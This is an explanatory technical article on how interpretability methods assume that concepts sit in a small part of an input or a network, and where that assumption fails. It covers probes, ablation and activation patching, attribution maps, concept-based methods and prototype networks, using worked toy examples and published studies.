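# Locality assumptions in interpretability methods and where they break

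## What it means for a concept to have a place in a network

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Designers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody knows in advance what each weight will do, so much of the research involves locating things. Researchers use heat maps to mark the pixels behind a classification, and probes to find a direction in the network's internal state that tracks whether a sentence is true. In ablation studies, they switch off parts of the network to find the component that a behaviour depends on.

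Such results assume locality, meaning that a small, identifiable part of the input or the network carries the concept or behaviour and one can ignore the rest. This is sometimes true, but training does not guarantee it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, layers or any other unit of their architecture.

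### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in text and square patches in an image, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in.

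Layers contain attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each other position it has access to and copies part of the information there into the current position's stream. An MLP block is a small, ordinary neural network that processes each position separately. At the end, a linear map turns the stream into logits, the scores from which the model picks its output.

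This design allows a position's stream to carry information about tokens other than its own, and Elhage and colleagues think the stream often has space reserved for it. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Units in convolutional networks, an older type of image model, have a more obvious spatial position. Each unit takes input from a small window of the layer below. The pixels that can influence a unit form its receptive field, which grows with depth. For example, if a unit takes input from a 3×3 window of units, and each of those takes input from a 3×3 window of pixels, the first unit depends on 5×5 pixels. After many layers the receptive field can cover most of the image, although the unit still has one position on the network's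 internal grid. In a vision transformer, a single attention layer can let every patch influence every other.

### Local codes, distributed codes and superposition

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined a local representation as one that gives each entity its own computing element. This scheme is easy to understand because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge it holds. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation, in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Early researchers who studied neurons one at a time found that many were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads.

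The term "distributed" covers more than one arrangement. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents "red square" by activating two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on/off units have sixteen patterns, but in general no linear readout can then pick out "red". In the local code, a readout that adds up the four neurons for red objects predicts "red" perfectly, but Olah argues that one should hardly say this network has a "red" feature, since it has four features that happen to share a colour.

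Superposition is the storage of more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a flat disc, 120° apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. Each arrow stands for a concept, and the network's activation is the sum of the arrows whose concepts are present. To read a concept back, project the activation onto its arrow and set negative results to zero, an operation known as a ReLU. Any two arrows have an inner product of −½, which gives:

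| Concepts present | Raw readings (1, 2, 3) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept is recovered exactly when it is present alone, and at half strength when one other is present. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish them. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present together. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes toy networks in which training produced superposition when the concepts were sparse and the network had a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. When either condition was missing, the networks stored the most important concepts at right angles and dropped the others.

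In the three-arrow picture, each concept has its own direction, but none has a neuron to itself because the plane has only two axes. Whether the code is local therefore depends on whether a direction counts as a place. Sparse autoencoders search activations for a large dictionary of such directions, in the hope that concepts can be located by direction where they could not be located by neuron. There is some evidence that concepts add as vectors in real networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a vision transformer's vector for a picture of an elephant, plus its vector for a picture of a pink ball, comes close to its vector for a picture of both, though this doesn't show how many concepts share the space.

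### Four claims in one

Saying that a concept has a place in a network involves at least four claims, which researchers test in different ways.

- The place contains the concept: one can decode the concept from the activation there. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations.
- The model uses the concept there: changing that part of the activation changes what the model does.
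- The place is necessary: without it, an otherwise intact model loses the behaviour.
- The place is sufficient: with only this place intact, the behaviour still occurs.

The definitions of necessity and sufficiency follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which pairs necessity with ablation and sufficiency with activation patching, the copying of activations from one run of a model into another. Patching can test both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which does not. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests necessity by showing whether the behaviour breaks. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency by showing whether the behaviour returns.

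A place that is necessary or sufficient must have some causal influence on the output, so the network uses it in a weak sense, but hardly anything else follows.

Containment, in particular, implies very little about use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many different probes can reach the same accuracy through different directions, and accuracy alone does not reveal which of those directions, if any, the model uses. For example, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where closing a bracket correctly depends on which opening bracket is the most recent one still open. Probes could read both the nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, the depth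 probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Deleting a small subspace for distance had almost no effect on accuracy, while deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it substantially. The models relied on a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner. Blocking it cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a randomly chosen link.

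The models do seem to use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues say at one point that only the innermost open bracket is causally used, but in further interventions on the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes where to attend, they found that the depth and distance directions help steer the crucial link. The earlier experiment therefore shows that the models contain depth and distance information without needing it, but doesn't show that they leave it unused.

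In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a twelve-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background, which it did without error. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that held objects could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from object patches, yet replacing the activation of one square in a one-object image with that of the same square in a two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. With more objects, such swaps often moved the answer only part of the way toward the other image's count, so these patches seem to carry only part of the count.

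A poor probe score needs as much caution as a good one. Shi and colleagues consider two rare concepts that share a single dimension, where one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance of each, however rare they become. An auditor using a linear probe could easily report that neither concept is present.

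Similar gaps appear for more important concepts than bracket depth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. The features closest to the probe's direction predicted the model's behaviour poorly. Features chosen for both their closeness and how strongly they were active flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features chosen for closeness alone.

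Necessity does not imply containment either. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on every input and later layers multiply their results by it. Setting the unit to zero destroys every behaviour of the network, so the unit is necessary for all of them, but no probe could read anything from it because its output never varies.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit (a small subgraph of components that together produce a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting the head's output breaks the completion. Restoring that output in a run on random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does, but only because its clean activation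 already reflects the computation of the earlier components. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would therefore miss the head, even though the completion depends on it.

### Three small networks and two tests

Three toy networks illustrate the same point with numbers. Each outputs 1 when intact. The first two networks each have two units, a = b = 1, with output y = max(a, b) in one and y = min(a, b) in the other. In the third, y is the sum of 100 units that contribute 0.01 each. To remove a unit, we set it to zero. To restore a unit, we start with every unit at zero and return that unit to its original value.

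| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | Sum of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one unit removed | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Output with only one unit restored | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Losses from all single removals, added up | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gains from all single restorations, added up | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who only removes units will call the min network local, since removing unit a destroys the output, but will find almost no effect in the max and sum networks. They therefore can't distinguish redundancy (max) from diffuseness (sum). Someone who only restores units will call the max network local and find almost no effect in the other two, so they can't distinguish joint dependence (min) from diffuseness. Using both tests classifies all three networks correctly.

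The last two rows show why adding up importance scores can mislead. The total output is 1, but the effects of removing each component alone sum to 0 under max and 2 under min. They sum to the total output only in the additive network. But a scan of that network for components with an effect above 5% would find none, even though the hundred units jointly produce the whole output.

Whether a unit passes these tests also depends on the input. If a = 1 and b = 0 in the same max network, removing a lowers the output to 0 and restoring a brings it back to 1, so a passes both tests. The units were redundant only on the input where both were active, and a study that used only other inputs would miss the redundancy.

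Any of these networks passes both tests if all of its units are taken together, so locality depends on how small a set can still pass. Two units are enough for max and min on the original input, whereas keeping 95% of the sum takes 95 units out of 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires, for strong evidence of a circuit, that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement preserve it, and the effect carry over to new examples. This standard works well for a set of components already proposed, but applied to one component at a time, it would reject every unit of the sum and, at a = b = 1, both units of max.

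Real models contain all three patterns. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call them AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to min, max and sum. They proved that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. They then used the differences between the two methods' results to label connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must work out which of two people receives something. To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. In their results, ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output. Since most methods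 for finding circuits rely on noising, they are prone to miss redundant paths, including backup components that take over only after an ablation (self-repair).

### Explanations that hold only near one input

"Local" has another common meaning in this field. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of a classifier at an input x as a region around x together with a simple classifier meant to match the real one inside that region. Several popular tools fit this definition, including Anchors, which gives a box within which the decision stays mostly constant, and gradient methods, which implicitly give a small ball with a linear function on it. SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the input features, does not fit, because it is unclear what region or simple classifier its scores refer to.

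This is locality in the space of possible inputs, which is independent of locality in the network. Adding up the units explains the hundred-unit sum for every input, but no small place in the network carries the output. Near a = 1, b = 0, the max network has a one-unit explanation, y = a, which fails when b exceeds a. From here on, "local" refers to a place in the input or the network unless otherwise stated.

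### Methods and the assumptions behind them

Different methods presuppose different places, and the result each one usually reports supports only part of the full claim.

| Method | Place it assumes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (a score for each pixel or input token) | An image region or a few tokens | Use |
| Prototype network (compares image parts with learned examples) | An image patch | Containment |
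| Reading a single token's activation | One token position | Containment |
| Linear probe | A direction or small subspace in one layer | Containment |
| Sparse autoencoder | One dictionary direction in one layer | Containment; use, after an intervention |
| Crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder over several layers) | One dictionary entry shared by those layers | Containment; use, after an intervention |
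| Ablation or noising | A component, or an activation at one layer and position | Necessity |
| Denoising | A component, or an activation at one layer and position | Sufficiency |
| Circuit discovery | A small subgraph | Sufficiency and sometimes necessity of the subgraph |

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that researchers seldom spell these assumptions out. They study identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experimental result to establish a causal claim. They audited ten mechanistic papers, hand-picked from four lines of work. None had a section on identification assumptions; six discussed them in part and four not at all. None offered a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five presented a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as evidence for a causal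 claim without explaining what would make it evidence, and three more did this to some extent. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

A follow-up with two coders covered thirty papers and again found no dedicated sections on assumptions. It counted 19 or 26 papers that let a validation score stand in for an assumption, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements. The follow-up adds less evidence than it seems to, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract can hardly reveal whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. Their agreement on how far papers disclosed their assumptions was also low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence therefore comes mostly from the ten-paper audit, which had a single coder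 and a hand-picked sample. The audit is fair evidence that the omission occurs in prominent work, but Lin and Liu do not offer it as an estimate of how common the omission is.

Lin and Liu recommend that a paper state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the chosen components cover every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. For probing, they include "causal locality", the assumption that a few neurons or a small subspace hold the relevant representation. Lin and Liu point out that if this assumption fails, an ablation with no effect may mean that the representation is distributed rather than absent. Ablating any single unit in the hundred-unit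 network gives this kind of null result, a drop from 1 to 0.99.

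## Attribution maps and concepts that have no region in the image

An attribution map scores each pixel or input token, and users usually see the scores as a heat map over the image. Regardless of the scoring method, the map can only show that some places matter more than others. This works when a classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, but it is less clear what the map should show when the classifier relies on a blurred background, the difference between two patches, or the absence of an object.

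### Four ways to score a pixel

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes gradient saliency as taking the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large gradient marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score most. But gradients describe only small changes. If the score is min(x, 1) and the pixel's value x is 3, the gradient is zero, although setting the pixel to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

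Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path. One picks a baseline x′, often a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the input x. For a network F, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the pixel's score is 3 × ⅓ = 1. The method is complete, meaning that the scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out this formula, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore show how to divide an output among the features, but leave open whether it is sensible to do so.

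*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides credit among features using the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Features not yet added take their values from a baseline, usually a sample of the training data. In the earlier network max(a, b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, whichever unit is added first gets all the credit, so each averages ½, even though neither is necessary for the output.

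*Grad-CAM* (2016) works on a convolutional network's internal grid, typically in the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps A¹, …, Aᴷ, each recording one filter's responses across the grid. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight αₖ per map. The heat map is then

H = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

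where the ReLU discards cells that count against the class. H is only as fine as the layer's grid, which is 14 × 14 in the networks VGG and AlexNet. Bilinear interpolation then stretches it to the size of the image. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell has to cover a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

This upsampling step assumes that a cell's score belongs to the pixels directly beneath it, but the cell's receptive field usually covers a much larger area. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to vision transformers by reshaping the last block's token activations into a grid, even though attention has already mixed information between patches. It reports that larger models do not reliably produce better-localised maps.

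All four methods assign a score to each location. Integrated gradients and SHAP produce scores that sum to a change in the output, while Grad-CAM sums feature maps and overlays the result on the image.

### Contrast and brightness

A model that detects contrast in a two-pixel image might compute f = (x₁ − x₂)². If the first pixel is white and the second is black, the input is (1, 0) and f = 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline follows the path (α, 0) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ along this path is 2α, which integrates to 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1. The second pixel stays at its baseline value, so x₂ gets a score of 0, even though changing it to 1 would reduce f to 0.

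Changing the baseline changes the answer:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

SHAP gives the same scores if it uses the same single baselines. Every row sums to 1, as completeness requires, and the calculations are correct. The problem is that contrast is a relation between the pixels, and the method has to divide it between them. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) also questions whether a score of 0 marks an uninformative input.

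The plain gradient does better at (1, 0), where it is 2 for one pixel and −2 for the other, correctly showing that both matter. At (1, 1), however, both gradients are zero, so the output seems not to depend on either pixel, even though the model compares them.

Suppose a model outputs the mean brightness of 100 pixels, of which 40 are white and 60 black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each white pixel a score of 0.01 and each black pixel 0. The white pixels' scores are accurate, since turning any one of them black lowers the output by 0.01. But turning a black pixel white would raise the output by the same amount, even though its score is 0. The heat map is a faint copy of the image, so if the white pixels form a cat, a viewer could easily conclude that the model recognises cats. Shuffling the pixels would destroy the cat and leave the output unchanged.

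### What a score implies about the model's behaviour

A baseline can cause trouble even when a model depends on only one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value. For example, would raising an applicant's credit score raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan? The user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between the two hypotheses. The theorem has four premises:

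- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline has some weight outside the interval that the user is asking about. A black image normally meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

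Under these premises, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. If sensitivity and specificity are a rule's worst-case rates of correct answers under the two respective hypotheses, then specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and a coin toss achieves equality.

Three small models show why. Each has one feature with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, so by completeness the feature's score must be f(1) − f(0).

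| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | Near x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Rising | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Falling | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Rising | 0 |

A and B have the same score but respond in opposite directions, while C has a score of zero and is as sensitive as A. The general proof likewise keeps the behaviour inside the interval and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any desired value. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, but Shapley values don't justify that inference.

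The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and training may favour models whose scores are more informative. It covers only methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes Grad-CAM. Plain gradients provably detect sensitivity if the interval is small enough, and all the usual methods work for a linear model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests varied one pixel at a time, whereas people look for regions in heat maps, so these tests are weaker evidence about ordinary use than the tabular ones. The theorem itself extends to groups of features.

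### Planted shortcuts

People often use attribution maps to look for shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use by planting shortcuts. They trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a Gaussian blur of the background to the training images of one class.

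To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the linked class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. The correct map for a spurious model highlights only the signal, and they could draw it because they knew where they had put each signal. This includes the blur, which occupies the background.

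"Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tests three types of explanation. The feature attribution methods are gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals in the backward pass). The concept activation method is TCAV, which measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The training-point ranking method is influence functions, which estimate which training images most affect a prediction.

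For attribution maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods.

| Maps compared | Signal | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, signal present, against the correct map | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
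| Spurious against normal model, signal absent | Tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| | Blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| Spurious against normal model, signal present | Tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| | Blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |
| Normal model, signal present, against the spurious model's correct map | Tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps found the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, and did similarly on the stripes. They largely missed the blur, probably because blur, like contrast, depends on how neighbouring pixels differ, so no individual pixel is blurred. The figures for blur are uncertain, because an appendix table that seems to report the same comparison for hand X-rays gives 0.49–0.92. The paper's text agrees with the low figures.

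The last row of the table shows false alarms, in which maps of normal models highlighted the tag even though those models ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient map of a normal model was closer to the "correct" map (0.76) than the map of a model that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that attribution maps don't reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal when the user has only images without that signal. The evidence for this is weaker. On such images, the maps of spurious and normal models were only weakly similar for every method except guided backpropagation, so the maps did differ. None of the measures compares two normal models, so it is hard to know how much difference to expect by chance. Still, a user who has only the suspect model has nothing to compare it with, and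 a changed map of a hand wouldn't show that the model relies on a tag missing from the image.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, its scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. Training-point ranking responded to all three signals if the user started with a test image containing the signal.

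In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave spurious models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV users rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2, while SmoothGrad users still gave them a median of 3.

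These results are partly dated, because the networks were a ResNet-50 and a six-layer convolutional network, and all the explanation methods date from 2018 or earlier. Later methods can score named concepts and detect some shortcuts that people cannot see, but they still need either someone to supply the right concept or attribute, or a segmentation model that can outline it.

### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

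One response is to measure how much a concept contributed as well as where it appears. Visual-TCAV, by De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), starts with example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of other images. It subtracts the average activations of the second set from those of the first and averages the result over positions, which gives one weight per feature map. A weighted sum of an image's feature maps, followed by a ReLU, then shows where the network detects the concept. To measure the concept's contribution to a class, the method applies integrated gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, weights the scores by their association with the concept, and adds them up within the area where the concept appears.

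De Santis and colleagues tested this on networks that classify cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They pasted a lettered tag onto a varying share of the training images: C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. The network trained with tags on every image unexpectedly learned to call anything without a C or a T a zebra, whether or not there was a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a score near zero. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the entire image, which fairly reflects the absence of a C or a T anywhere in it, but a user could hardly work that out from the map.

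Visual-TCAV could not have revealed the rule either. It counts a concept's contribution only where the concept appears, so a missing tag gets a score near zero however much its absence affects the prediction. De Santis and colleagues also note that the scores of different concepts do not add up to the prediction, so the scores cannot show whether the user has left out an important concept.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) removes the need to choose concepts by hand. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in the images. ConEx builds a concept vector from the segments it finds, weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when its region is blanked out, and combines the results into one heat map. A standard test reveals an image's pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the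 model recovers its prediction. On this test, using ImageNet and a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1, against 54.8 for Grad-CAM, 49.1 for integrated gradients and 47.0 for SHAP. Its gain over the best competing method, a newer relative of integrated gradients that scored 58.0, was small.

ConEx also depends on regions more heavily than Visual-TCAV does. It keeps only concepts that the segmentation model can outline in at least 15% of a class's images and that together cover enough of the object. This excludes contrast, overall brightness and absence, which have no outline. A hospital tag has an outline but would tend to fail the coverage test because it lies outside the hand. The filter gives clear explanations of objects such as birds and scooters, but it could remove the concepts an auditor hopes to find. For now, ConEx's heat maps work only with convolutional networks.

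Both methods assume that a concept vector captures the intended concept, which may not be true. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 concepts, collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probes never saw the concept in training, yet identified it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals. The probe for "car" seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation. Vectors made by subtracting averages, as in Visual-TCAV and ConEx, were very similar to those from ordinary probes. ConEx's use of segments should help, since training vectors to match a concept's outline reduced the influence of the background in the same study.

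### Comparing maps across a dataset

Some shortcuts are invisible to people but leave a pattern across many attribution maps. OSCAR (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three models to detect such patterns. The first is the model being audited, for example a lung disease classifier. The second performs the same task but was trained on data balanced by a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The third predicts that attribute. OSCAR divides each model's attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over a test set. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, beyond what the balanced model's ranking can explain.

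Achara and colleagues tried this on faces labelled for blond hair and on chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs. When label and sex almost always went together in the audited models' training data, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they added counterexamples to that data, the partial correlation fell below zero for faces but mostly drifted towards zero for X-rays. They interpret this as a difference between localised and diffuse cues. Signs of sex occupy particular parts of a face, whereas in a chest X-ray they may include the shadow of breast tissue across much of the image. They acknowledge that they can't be sure, partly because the fluid itself has no fixed position.

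The results of an attempted repair fit this interpretation. Reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had flagged raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on faces from 21% to 75% in the worst-performing group, defined by label and sex. On X-rays, accuracy in that group rose only from 26% to 30%, and with another architecture it fell slightly. If a cue is spread across the whole image, locating it gives little help in reducing its influence.

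OSCAR also distinguishes whether a model uses an attribute from whether it merely encodes it. On the face data, a linear probe could read sex from the balanced ResNet-50 almost as well as from the skewed one (0.97 against 0.98, where 0.5 is chance), though the balanced model relied on it far less. But the method requires roughly aligned images, attribution maps that track the model's evidence, and labels for the suspected attribute. It can therefore help with shortcuts that people cannot see, but only if someone already suspects the attribute involved.

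### Repeated model evaluation

The simplest alternative is to change the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided there is a limit L on how steeply its output can change. One samples n random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports sensitivity if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with a probability of at least

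1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each sample has at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five samples reveal it at least 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.

A blurred background involves thousands of pixels, which have too many combinations to search. But a user who suspects that a model relies on blur can treat it as a single feature, apply it to a few hundred images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues did essentially this to establish which of their models relied on the blur, before testing whether the attribution maps could detect it.

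## Prototype parts and the pixels they really depend on

An attribution map explains a classifier after training, so it can misdescribe what the classifier does. Researchers designed prototype networks to avoid that problem. Such a network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples, and its explanation is meant to show the user those comparisons. The network compares vectors from one of its last layers, but the user sees patches of pixels, so the explanation is accurate only if each vector represents the patch shown for it.

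### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and tested it mainly on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network works as follows:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the image into a grid of H × W vectors. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels the grid is 7 × 7, so each cell lies over a square of 32 × 32 pixels.
2. The network compares every vector on the grid with every prototype, a learned vector of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. If d is the distance between the two vectors, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where the small constant ε keeps the result finite.
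3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity anywhere on the grid.
4. A linear layer combines the 2,000 maxima into a score for each species. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others, and later training pushes the negative weights towards zero.
5. For the explanation, ProtoPNet stretches each prototype's 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of pixels.

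During training, the procedure also replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from the training images of its species, so the user can view it as a box on a real photograph. In one example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 under the formula. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same backbone without prototypes, and sometimes higher.

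### Reading a grid cell as a patch

ProtoPNet's box, like a Grad-CAM heat map, is based on the assumption that each cell's value comes from the pixels beneath it. Classification doesn't require any assumption about location, but ProtoPNet relies on this one twice to show its matches, for the new image and for the training photograph that illustrates the prototype.

Nothing in the class score enforces the assumption. Since the network takes a maximum over the whole grid, shuffling the 49 cells would move the boxes but leave every score unchanged. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about transposing the grid. A real convolutional network does keep its cells in order, but the paper reports that most backbones in earlier work on prototype networks have a mean receptive field of 100% of the image at this layer. The smallest,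 for VGG19, is about 70%. The box therefore marks a small part of the image, even though the vector it is used to explain can depend on most or all of it.

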